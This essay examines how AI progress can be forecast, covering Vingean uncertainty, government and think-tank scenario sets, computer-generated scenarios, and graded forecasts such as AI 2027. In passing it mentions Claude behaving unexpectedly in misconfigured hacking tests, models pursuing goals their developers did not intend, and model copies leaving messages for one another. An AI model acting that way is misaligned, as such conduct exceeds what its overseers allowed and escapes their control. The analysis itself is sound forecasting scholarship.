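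They could make the bet because in 1968 everyone involved understood chess, computers and what it meant to win. First Things' *What Science Cannot Know* relays Rescher's point that the ancient Romans could not have predicted the effects of computers on society, because they had never conceived of such machines. So a forecaster needs to understand what an invention would do, even without knowing how it would be designed. This is rarely an obstacle for AI forecasts about human work, because we already know what it is to prove a theorem, break into a network or run a software project. It is more of an obstacle when a machine does something that no person has done or had a reason to name.

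People can also describe a function correctly and misjudge whether it is possible. Rescher recounts that when Frederick Soddy speculated about atomic bombs, the Nobel laureate physicist Robert Millikan responded that much usable atomic energy was highly improbable. Rescher takes this as evidence that experts forecast science badly, but it also shows that someone can describe a function before anyone has a workable design. A planner who relied only on Millikan's estimate would have ignored the bomb, whereas one who wrote scenarios could have included it as a branch without first deciding who was right.

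A forecast of function also leaves out much that planners want to know. Someone in 1968 who correctly expected a machine to beat the world chess champion might easily have assumed that it could also hold a conversation, since every human champion could, but Deep Blue could not. Similarly, a forecast that a model will finish month-long software projects doesn't settle whether it will also be good at persuading people or hiding its mistakes, because those abilities depend partly on how its developers build it.

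### Vinge's wall and Yudkowsky's answer

Even forecasts of function might fail if the inventor is a machine far more intelligent than the forecaster. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he tried to write something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell told Vinge that he couldn't write it and neither could anyone else.

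In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, it will probably create still more intelligent successors at shorter and shorter intervals. Existing models of the world would then stop working. He reported that writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". He also expected the arrival of such intelligence to surprise people, perhaps even the researchers involved, who might think they were only adjusting some parameters.

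Vinge nevertheless made forecasts about both the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence and what might follow. He wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a range he based on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The outcomes he discussed included human extinction and a world in which machines treat people much as people treat animals.

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind, and the difference helps to explain how far scenarios can describe them. The first thinks like a person but much faster. Vinge could reason about this kind by imagining a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers and so has years of subjective time to plan an escape. The second thinks better as well as faster. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would produce any human insight. A scenario about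 AI researchers who are merely fast is therefore much easier to write than one about minds that understand things we cannot.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, agreed that people can't predict exactly what a smarter mind will do, but argued that they can still know something about it. He called this state of mind Vingean uncertainty. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains the idea with the chess program Deep Blue. If you could predict its every move, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. The stronger you think the program is, the more confident you are that it will win, but the less sure you are of its next move.

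Yudkowsky makes this more precise with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you can do no better than give each a probability of 5%. RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities. You have the same expectations about either player's next move, but you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play terribly. If Deep Blue makes a strange move, you suspect that it has found something you missed, whereas you would put the same move by RandomBlue down to chance. Someone who could trace every possible game to its end could not give the moves the same probabilities and still hold such different beliefs about the outcomes. People can, because they can't do that calculation and their guesses about single moves don't reflect everything they know from Deep Blue's aim of winning.

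This answer to Vinge works only if the forecaster knows what the machine is trying to achieve and that it is strong enough to succeed. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win because they had built it to do so. Developers of language models choose the rewards, but a trained model may pursue something slightly different from what they reward. Chess also strictly limits what a program can do. As Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out, a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over.

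Access to a computer network gives an AI system far more options. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* warns that people may correctly expect a superintelligent system to reach its goals and still fail to foresee the harmful side effects. Claude's behaviour in the misconfigured hacking tests is a mild example, because its developers knew its goal but did not know where it would look.

A scenario writer can therefore sometimes describe the likely outcome of a contest involving a much smarter system, but should leave the winning strategy unspecified. Arbital applies the same principle to agents that build their own successors, so having an AI system make the forecast doesn't remove the limit.

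### A new idea and a larger model

People sometimes cite Popper to explain why nobody can say what the next AI model will be able to do. His argument does apply to new algorithmic ideas. Nearly all of today's language models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A forecaster who had described it fully in 2015 would have invented it. Without inventing it, forecasters could only have said that someone would find a network design that handled language much better, and they might have put a probability and a date on that.

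Predicting the abilities of a larger model of a known type doesn't require foreseeing an invention, because its developers already have the design, the data and the training procedure. They lack a measurement of those abilities, which they can usually get only by building the model and testing it. Meteorologists forecast tomorrow's temperature before anyone can measure it, and OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss shows that developers can sometimes do the same for a model that doesn't exist yet. It is logically possible to find an equally good rule for predicting skill at hacking or mathematics. Some abilities may have no such rule, but we would need experiments to find out.

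Most of the surprise over Mythos Preview fits this second case, because Anthropic's scale for exploits already included the level the model reached. Better evidence about how exploit skill grows with training might have improved the forecast of when a model would reach that level.

Real models rarely fit one case perfectly, because developers change their methods as well as the size of the network. This matters for extrapolation because, as Jordan (1963) explains in *Philosophy and Ideology*, a trend continues only while certain conditions hold. We never know all of those conditions, so we can't tell how long the trend will last.

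Broad trends can still continue through many changes of method. Epoch's capabilities index rose at a fairly steady rate while companies kept introducing techniques that no forecaster could have listed beforehand. This is some evidence against the strongest reading of Popper, that nobody can predict anything about the growth of knowledge. Forecasters can estimate the combined effect of many inventions without foreseeing any one of them, just as an insurer can estimate next year's claims without knowing whose house will burn down. The estimate is least reliable when one invention matters more than all the others combined.

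## Building a set of contrasting scenarios

When a single invention could matter more than all the others, planners need more than one trend line, so they usually write several scenarios and must choose which ones. The four-box grid that Peter Schwartz popularised has room for only two uncertainties. Frontier AI involves more, including how fast models will improve, who will have access to them, whether they will do what their developers intend, and how governments will react. General morphological analysis is a method for building scenarios from more than two uncertainties.

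Planners start by choosing the critical uncertainties and giving each a range of possible values. Taking one value from each range produces a combination, which is the outline of a scenario. Planners then compare the values two at a time and ask whether both could hold in the same world. For example, they might decide that AI can't replace large numbers of workers if businesses barely use it, and discard every combination that contains both values. Finally, they select a few remaining combinations that differ greatly from one another and write each one up as a story.

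### The UK government's 32 and 15,625 combinations

The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has built two sets of AI scenarios with this method. It consulted more than 70 experts to make the first set for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and later published it as *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). The five uncertainties were how capable AI would be, who would own it and have access to it, how safe it would be, how much people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate. GO-Science gave each uncertainty two extreme values, which allows 2^5 = 32 combinations.

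There are 10 ways to choose two of the five uncertainties, and each choice gives four pairs of values, so a full check takes 40 judgements. This is no quicker than reading all 32 combinations, but each pair that planners rule out removes eight combinations at once, because the other three uncertainties have 2^3 possible sets of values. GO-Science cut the list to 13 combinations, and experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

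GO-Science's June 2026 update of *AI Scenarios 2030* separates job losses from AI use. It now has six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5, which allow 5^6 = 15,625 combinations. Checking the scores in pairs takes 375 checks, because there are 15 pairs of uncertainties and 25 pairs of values for each. A panel could do this in a few days, whereas reading an outline of every combination would be impractical.

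The consistency checks alone don't narrow the combinations to a usable set. A combination of six values contains 15 pairs, and it survives only if the panel accepts all of them. If the panel accepted each pair independently with probability q, about 15,625·q^15 combinations would survive on average. That is about 3,200 if it accepts 90% of pairs, 550 if it accepts 80%, and 7 if it accepts 60%. Real judgements aren't independent, so these figures are rough, but a panel that rules out only clearly impossible pairs will still have hundreds or thousands of combinations left. Experts then have to choose a handful of them on grounds other than consistency.

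Pairwise checks also miss contradictions among three values, which people notice only when they read the whole combination. For example, it is hard to believe in a world where AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, businesses use it everywhere, and few people lose their jobs. Yet any two of these could be true together. AI could outperform experts without costing many jobs if few businesses used it. Businesses could use AI everywhere without cutting many jobs if it mostly assisted their staff. And businesses could certainly use very capable AI everywhere.

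GO-Science writes that it used the same method in 2026. However, an annex matches four of the five new scenarios with an old one, which suggests that the writers mostly revised the earlier set rather than searching the 15,625 combinations again. The new scenarios are still well spread by one measure. No two share more than one score, so together they contain 75 of the 375 pairs of values, the most that five scenarios can contain.

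### What GO-Science had to change

In this table, the number before each arrow is the score of the closest 2023 scenario. Job losses had no score of their own in 2023.

| 2026 scenario (closest 2023 scenario) | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn (AI Disappoints) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 1 | 3 → 3 |
| Open Frontier (AI "Wild West") | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 3 | 2 → 2 |
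| Augmented Growth (new) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy (AI Disrupts the Workforce) | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 4 | 1 → 1 |
| Take-Off (Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge) | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 5 | 2 → 1 |

(The annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, while the scenario itself gives it a 3.)

Open Frontier has more capable AI than its 2023 predecessor, "Wild West", but its capability score is 1, down from 3. Wild West had a wide range of moderately capable systems, whereas in Open Frontier AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. The score fell because GO-Science wanted the scenario to represent a slowdown, and because it scores capability relative to the present, so even a 1 now means AI substantially better than that of 2026. The two sets of scores are therefore not on the same scale.

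Most developments between the two exercises were surprising, at worst, only in their extent. One 2023 scenario, AI Disappoints, described a 2030 in which AI had improved somewhat since the early 2020s and investors were looking for the next big thing. After rapid progress, GO-Science now considers it unlikely that AI will conclusively disappoint, but other scenarios in the 2023 set already included very capable AI.

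In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs, and China has since become the leader in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The "Wild West" scenario included capable systems in the hands of many actors, including authoritarian states, so a reader who had prepared for it would have recognised this development. The shift in US policy from safety towards growth also fits the 2023 scenarios, since none of them scored above 3 for cooperation.

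The old axis for use caused more trouble because it mixed how widely people use AI with what AI does to their jobs. GO-Science separated the two after comments from peer reviewers. On the old axis, a world where most businesses use AI and most workers keep their jobs could look the same as one with mass unemployment. The 2023 exercise also deliberately left out largely benign scenarios. If something like Augmented Growth happens, it will be a surprise of kind to anyone who prepared with only the 2023 scenarios.

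Claude Mythos Preview is harder to classify. None of the 2023 summaries describes a company that withholds a model because of its hacking skill and chooses who may use it. The "Wild West" scenario did include tools for malicious use, so the event was only a surprise of degree for a security team that had prepared for them. For a health ministry that suddenly needed to get its hospitals onto Anthropic's list of selected organisations, it was a surprise of kind, because the summaries mention no such problem.

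GO-Science concluded that its uncertainties still captured the main questions about AI. It may have chosen them well, but the axes are so broad that almost any news about AI would fit somewhere on them. That is a much lower standard than describing a branch that someone could have prepared for.

The revision also dropped some useful combinations. In the 2023 set, the scenario Unpredictable Advanced AI combined the highest capability with little use, and Knife's Edge combined it with a good safety score. GO-Science has since merged the two into Take-Off, which has heavy use and the worst possible safety score, and is now the only scenario with the highest capability. GO-Science acknowledges that very capable AI could have low adoption, for example if access were heavily constrained, but no scenario in the new set shows this. Officials who want to test a policy against AI that outperforms experts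 and stays under control will have to write that scenario themselves.

### Are there too many combinations?

Stefan Michel, a professor at the Swiss business school IMD, thinks numbers like these make scenario planning useless for AI. In IMD's *Why the future of AI marks the end of scenario planning* (2023), he listed 24 technologies that interact with AI development, from quantum computing to smart cities. He used ChatGPT to calculate how many combinations they could form, got 16,777,239, and concluded that nobody could follow them all.

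The published count is slightly wrong. Each technology is either in a combination or not, so 24 technologies give 2^24 = 16,777,216 combinations. One of these is empty and 24 contain a single technology, which leaves 16,777,191 in which at least two technologies interact. The published figure is larger than even the total number of combinations. It is what you get if you subtract the empty combination but add the 24 single technologies instead of subtracting them. The error doesn't affect Michel's argument, because 16,777,191 combinations are also too many for anyone to follow.

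A bigger problem is that the argument would rule out scenario planning for almost anything. Any 24 yes-or-no factors have this many combinations, including 24 that influence the price of oil. Michel thinks the method worked for oil because the price was a single critical uncertainty, but many things affected that price, and Wack's team worked out which of them mattered. AI planners can narrow Michel's list in the same way. Its entries for advanced machine learning algorithms and deep learning overlap heavily, and wearable technology will hardly affect what the next frontier model can do. Even the full list has only 276 pairs of technologies.

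Planners can also cover every pair of 24 technologies with eight scenarios rather than millions. Each technology advances quickly in scenario 1 and in three of the other seven, with a different set of three for each technology. There are 35 ways to choose three scenarios from seven, which is enough for all 24. For any two technologies, the set then includes a scenario in which both advance quickly, one in which neither does, and one in which each advances without the other. Some of these scenarios would make little sense as stories, so planners would still have to use judgement. But the number of scenarios they need can grow much more slowly than the number of combinations.

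Michel is more convincing when he warns that interactions can produce outcomes that nobody would foresee by extending current trends. Some effects require three factors together, so checking factors only in pairs can miss them. Mythos Preview's hacking skill may be an example, if Anthropic is right that it came from combined improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

Michel recommends that companies learn by using AI and adjust as they go. This advice is sensible for a company that can change course cheaply, but less helpful to one that must decide now whether to build a data centre.

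### How other institutions chose

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used more uncertainties than GO-Science but gave each only two values. CFG's *The future of AI* (2025) presents five scenarios, from a slump in progress (a new "AI winter") to an intelligence explosion. CFG began with 25 uncertainties and kept nine that it considered relevant to decisions and as independent of one another as possible. It turned each into a true-or-false statement, usually with a definite threshold. For example, "powerful open-weight models" is true if anyone has published the parameters of a model trained with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations.

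Nine such statements allow 512 combinations. CFG went through pairs and triplets of values and discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It ruled out an escalating race between the US and China without automated AI research, because it doubted that governments would treat AI as a security priority without such automation. This is a prediction about governments, and rejecting a single pair removes 128 of the 512 combinations. CFG also left out powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse because it considered misuse more relevant to policy, although it did not think this combination unlikely.

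Another rejection depends on how far the US is ahead of China. CFG defines a narrow US lead as less than one year in its list of uncertainties, but as at least one year in its explanation of the rejection. Readers can catch this slip only because CFG published its reasoning in detail.

CFG revised the remaining outlines, about ten in all, with advice from 20 experts and grouped them into the five final scenarios, some with alternative endings. It excluded people with direct ties to the AI industry to stay independent of commercial interests. That is a good reason, but the exclusion also kept out the people most likely to know which AI skills are about to improve.

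CFG wrote its scenarios year by year, and some are identical until a particular event, so readers can see when two futures would start to differ. The project ran from August 2024 to April 2025, and AI changed enough in that time that CFG had to revise its work. After DeepSeek and other Chinese developers released competitive models, CFG gave its take-off scenario a new ending in which more countries take part in frontier development.

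CFG considered "discontinuous take-off", an uncertainty that bears directly on surprise, but left it out of the nine. In such a take-off, a developer goes from automating half of its AI research to having artificial superintelligence in less than a month. CFG reasoned that this would matter mostly by making AI more likely to end up with the wrong goals, which another uncertainty already covered. Leaving it out follows from the rule that the axes should be independent, but it means there is no axis for how suddenly AI improves.

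*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four scenarios that differ in the pace of progress. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published it as a working paper that doesn't represent its official views. The scenarios range from stalled to accelerated development and draw on expert opinion and the OECD's trial indicators of AI capability, according to a notice in the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. A set ordered by pace needs far fewer consistency checks, and it keeps attention on what AI can do.

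According to the same notice, the paper contributed to the safety assessment in the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, so that report is not a fully independent check on the OECD's scenarios. The other sets are also connected. Hobbs and Docherty also advised CFG, GO-Science cites their paper, and CFG used the UK's first set to support its choice of method. The UK, CFG and OECD sets all range from a slowdown to a rapid acceleration, but this agreement would be stronger evidence if the three groups had worked separately.

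### What the axes leave out

A single score for capability can't show that a model such as Mythos Preview improved more in hacking than in other areas. GO-Science recognises that progress is uneven, and its scenarios describe different skills separately. But Slow Burn and Open Frontier have almost identical accounts of what AI can do, and so do Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. The five scenarios therefore contain only three accounts of capability, and AI is especially strong at software engineering and cybersecurity in all of them. None describes AI that is brilliant at persuading people but mediocre at programming. The scenarios differ mostly in how people and governments react to AI, so they can do little to prepare anyone for a surprise about AI's abilities.

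True-or-false statements lose even more detail. CFG counts AI research as automated if AI could make the whole process at least three times as fast. Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview had sped up its research by less than a factor of two, so the statement would be false for that model, as it would be for a chatbot from 2022. CFG partly makes up for this by projecting each scenario's yearly score on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, from a best score of 0.75 in 2024. Scores rise by roughly 0.05 to 0.1 at a time where progress is gradual and by 0.2 to 0.25 where it is fast. CFG offers these figures as illustrations, not forecasts, but planners can still compare them with real results.

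GO-Science could split capability into two axes, one for skill at work that a computer can check and another for how far that skill carries over to other work. Seven axes would allow 78,125 combinations but need only 525 pairwise checks. That seems a modest amount of work, given that the other axes in the set all depend on what AI can do.

The ends of the axes are also a matter of opinion. GO-Science's 1 and 5 mark what seemed plausible for 2030 at the time of the update, and GO-Science states that they are not absolute limits. It had already had to redraw them after less than three years. If experts underestimate how far AI could go, they will set the top of the axis too low, and none of the 15,625 combinations will include what happens.

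Neither GO-Science nor CFG gives likelihoods for its scenarios. CFG wanted policymakers to consider each possibility and the decisions that could lead to it, and readers might well ignore a scenario labelled 5%. But without likelihoods, readers may judge how likely an outcome is by how many scenarios include it. Two of the five UK scenarios have slow progress, but the writers chose the scenarios for contrast, so this doesn't mean slow progress has a 40% chance.

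GO-Science also judges some likelihoods in words. In its key findings, it expects frontier development to remain highly concentrated, which implies that Open Frontier, where many companies and countries compete at the frontier, is one of the less likely scenarios. The report would have been easier to use if GO-Science had said so directly.

Finally, a factor that has no axis can't distinguish one scenario from another. GO-Science concedes that public trust could be one of the most important influences on AI adoption, but gives it no axis of its own. It also warns that slow progress could leave institutions more exposed to a sudden breakthrough later. That warning appears in the outlook to 2040 at the end of the Slow Burn scenario, so none of the five scenarios shows a long slowdown followed by a leap.

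### Generating scenarios by computer

A computer can examine far more combinations of events than experts in a workshop can, so it might find futures they would overlook. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program that builds scenarios out of events. The analyst lists the kinds of event that can happen, what must be true before each one, and what each one changes. The analyst also chooses the outcomes that distinguish one scenario from another and limits the number of events. The program searches every sequence within that limit and discards those that contradict themselves or in which somebody acts without a motive. It then returns one scenario for each outcome it can reach, without ranking the scenarios by likelihood.

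Abdelwahed and colleagues tried this on wars between six countries, starting from the countries' relations on 1 January 2021. They listed 65 kinds of event. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2^15 = 32,768 possible combinations of wars. With at most five events, the program reached eight of these combinations, which involved five pairs of countries. By January 2026, three of the five pairs had fought (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten pairs had.

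This is a good result, but the test was retrospective. The researchers wrote the rules knowing which wars had happened, and they counted even a two-day exchange of strikes as a war. They present the result as an illustration, not as a standalone test.

Their other trial, on shipping routes, is more instructive because the program missed two things for different reasons. In January 2024, Tesla, Volvo and other companies halted production at European plants because container ships were avoiding the Red Sea and parts arrived late. The list of events included late deliveries and stopped production lines, but the program couldn't reach a stoppage within its limit of five events. A higher limit could fix this in principle, although raising it to seven produced no additional outcomes. In Panama, drought reduced traffic through the canal, and the shipping company Maersk moved some of its cargo across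 the country by rail. The researchers hadn't put rail on their list, so the program would have missed it under any limit.

For AI, a program like this could help when planners know which events are possible but haven't combined them. Suppose an analyst in 2025 had listed three events: a model finds unknown flaws in software, a model turns flaws into working exploits, and a developer restricts a model's release. The program could have combined them into something close to what happened in April 2026, perhaps before anyone at a workshop thought of it. But if nobody had listed copies of a model leaving messages for one another, the program would never have produced a scenario with that event.

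The list would also be harder to compile for AI. For the wars, the researchers could use an existing catalogue of the ways countries threaten, sanction and attack one another, but for shipping they had none and had to assemble the events from five works. An analyst of AI would have to state what must be true before a model acquires a new skill, and even developers often don't know that.

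## Writing one detailed forecast story and grading it

Planners who generate many scenarios still have to decide which ones to take seriously. Someone who writes a forecast story makes that choice for readers by committing to one scenario. *AI 2027* is the best-known example, and its authors have already graded parts of it.

### How the authors wrote AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the *AI 2027* project. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) say they wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then each following period until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on trends, comments from more than 100 people, and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out how events might unfold. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

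The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which builds AI agents to speed up its own research. By early 2026, its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without the agents. During 2027, OpenBrain's systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming humans at everything. The authors first wrote an ending in which the race to build AI continues. They then added a "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Since they chose the second ending partly because it was hopeful, it is closer to an ordinary scenario than to a forecast.

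The year in the title was the authors' most likely date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they later added a note that their median dates were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and there is a 70% chance that AGI arrives after 2027. One co-author, replying to a rival forecast called *My AI predictions for 2027*, placed the story at roughly the 80th percentile of the speed they expected, which leaves about a one-in-five chance of faster progress.

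The authors are also much less sure of the later chapters. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extrapolated straight-line trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. After that, the story has AI speeding up AI research, and they thought the developments of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. Grades for 2025 and 2026 therefore mostly test the extrapolations and give little evidence about whether AI research will speed itself up as the story describes.

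### The grades for 2025

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) expresses its quantitative results as a pace, where 100% means that a measure moved as fast as in the story. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%, and in July they raised it to about 75% after a preliminary analysis of newer data.

They then used the pace to adjust their dates. If progress continues at pace p, an event that happens at date S in the story should really happen at about

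T = 2025.25 + (S − 2025.25)/p

where 2025.25 is the beginning of April 2025, when they published the story. At 65%, the full automation of coding moves from the start of 2027 to the end of that year, and superintelligence moves from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected growth in compute and research staff to slow down, so they adjusted these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

This method treats every error as an error of timing. That works well when progress is only faster or slower than predicted, as when revenue arrives six months late. But it can't represent events that never happen or that the authors never thought of, so they had to grade many of their claims in words.

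The overall figure also depends on how they averaged. When they averaged within categories first, the totals were between 58% and 66%. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They preferred the lower figures, which made their forecast look worse, for a good reason. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, and they were much less sure what models would be able to do with a given amount of it.

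| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the best score was about 72% at the time of the forecast, and models then made less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, but OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

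The grade for time horizons depends on which forecast curve is used. Lifland and Kokotajlo used METR's horizon at 80% success rather than the more usual 50%. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they originally shared, which contained an error, and 1.04 times as fast as on a curve that their April 2025 model actually produced.

The models' results are the same in both comparisons, but the 0.66 makes the forecast look much too fast, while the 1.04 makes it look slightly too cautious. The 0.66 is the fairer grade for the forecast readers saw, and the 1.04 is fairer for the model behind it. The 1.04 also involved some choice, because the authors took a central curve from among those that reached superhuman coding in March 2027 and adjusted for METR's later change to its tasks. They could have avoided most of this ambiguity by publishing a table of predicted horizons and dates alongside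 the graph.

A similar problem affects the measure most important to the plot, how much AI speeds up research on AI software. The newsletter Second Thoughts noted that the authors' own grade for this "uplift" was only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had lowered their estimate of uplift in April 2025, so most of the shortfall came from the revised starting point. To use invented numbers, suppose they had thought that AI multiplied research speed by 1.2 at the start and would multiply it by 1.5 by the time of grading. They later decide that the true figures were 1.0 at the start and 1.25 at grading. Uplift has then risen by 17% of the predicted gain if measured from the old starting point, but by 83% if measured from the new one.

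Their explanation is reasonable, but the lower level still makes the story's dates less likely. In the story, uplift reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026, and reaching that from a lower start will take longer.

### Critics of the timeline model

The story's dates rested partly on a separate mathematical model of when AI would match the best human programmers. The pseudonymous blogger titotal criticized this model in detail. A central issue was its assumption that each doubling of the time horizon could come faster than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months from any starting horizon, so a model like this can produce an early date almost regardless of how capable AI is today.

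The AI Futures Project, the authors' organisation, conceded in August 2026 that its method based on time horizons has "huge weaknesses". People disagree strongly about how much doublings in time horizon will speed up, and the speed-up assumed can change the predicted date enormously. It is also unclear what time horizon would amount to the full automation of coding.

Some contributors doubted the dates from the start. FutureSearch (2025), which co-authored the timeline forecast, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long as the other forecasters expected. Lifland's model gave December 2028, but he put his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes he didn't know about. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

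A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong recalled how an earlier forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra went wrong. She was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become, but one bad input threw off her otherwise careful model. She expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%.

The AI Futures Project has since added two other methods, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simplest version of the uplift method, uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2 and that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. He also estimates that once uplift reaches 20, a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its coding AI. For uplift to reach 20, uplift minus 1 must grow from 1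 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts that point in the spring of 2028.

The result depends heavily on present uplift, which nobody knows well. METR's study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought its sample biased the result downwards. The survey of Anthropic's staff about Mythos Preview gave an average of 4, which may well be too high. An uplift of 1.2 would put the date in 2029 and an uplift of 4 would put it in 2027, if the other two estimates stayed the same.

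Kokotajlo is somewhat more confident because all three methods give similar dates. This agreement would be stronger evidence if three separate groups had chosen the inputs. The authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before he set his own inputs.

### The grades for 2026

In its August update, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the story's pace. Part of the rise since February may come from a change in which predictions the project graded. It dropped some old compute predictions and the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified.

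The authors considered the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate. The next one, "China Wakes Up", was mostly wrong. It has the Chinese government starting to nationalise AI research and directing over 80% of new chips to one giant site, but nothing like this seems to have happened. Some details held up better. The chapter put the best Chinese company about six months behind OpenBrain, and Epoch's index suggests a gap of about seven. The authors overestimated how good security at leading American companies would be by now. Their biggest quantitative error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion, although they wonder whether they chose a poor survey question to measure it.

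In an outside review, Observer (2026) agreed that the forecast was right about coding agents but argued that it underestimated AI's early effects on jobs. The review cites unemployment of 5.7% among recent American graduates in late 2025, compared with 4.4% overall. These figures don't show that AI caused the gap, so this criticism is less well supported than the one about China.

A passage about hacking in AI 2027 deserves more credit than its graders gave it. In the late-2025 chapter, the training that teaches OpenBrain's model to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded this cautiously because they weren't sure how well models could hack without human help. Two months later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and likewise described its hacking skill as a side effect of other progress. A security team that had prepared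 for the passage would have recognised the event. But the passage would not have prepared anyone for Anthropic's decision to keep the model from general release, because OpenBrain releases its model after assuring the government that the model will refuse malicious requests.

### What 2026 looks like

Kokotajlo had already published a similar story, *What 2026 looks like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued year by year to 2026.

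*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions from the first three years:

| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

In total, 19 predictions were right, 9 were ambiguous or partly right, and 7 were wrong. The published totals for the last two categories are 8 and 6, which don't match the yearly figures. The share that were right fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. The evaluator rated every wrong prediction as at least somewhat speculative, so Kokotajlo did not miss anything that experts had agreed on.

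The evaluator spent about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after hearing from Lifland, who was about to publish AI 2027 with Kokotajlo. Still, getting more than half right is impressive for a story whose author never expected every detail to be correct.

Kokotajlo reviewed the story himself in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. His best prediction was the order of events. Programs that continue text would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves before answering, and then agents that call on other agents. He also foresaw training runs that cost over $100 million and American restrictions on selling chips to China, though he expected the restrictions in 2024 and they came in 2022.

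He was wrong about how fast companies would build new chip factories. He also expected developers to produce agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research instead. In his story, AI propaganda and censorship grew until different political groups had separate versions of the internet. He thinks he was probably wrong about this overall, but he is very uncertain how much AI propaganda there is because the people who run bots don't publish their results.

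### Did the political forecasts do worse?

In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that the technical forecasts in the 2021 story held up, while the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. Nardo sees the same pattern in AI 2027, whose technical forecasts are roughly on track but whose prediction about China was wrong. If this is right, forecasters who did well in the past may do worse from now on, because politics increasingly shapes what happens with AI.

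The evidence supports a weaker version of this claim. The evaluator of the 2021 story also had the impression that specific technical claims did better than broad social ones, though only from skimming the list. But Nardo's list of failures leaves out the technical ones, such as the role of games in training. It also leaves out the chip restrictions, a geopolitical prediction that was wrong only about the date. Nardo's list of mostly technical successes includes revenue and how companies shape what chatbots say about their feelings, which are at least as much about business and culture as technology. AI 2027 was too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified and uplift, both technical predictions.

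A fair test would require someone to sort the predictions into technical and political ones before knowing which came true. On present evidence, forecasters do best when they can extend a well-measured trend, and AI has many more such trends than politics. A technical prediction without a trend behind it, such as how developers would train agents, can fail just as badly as a political one.
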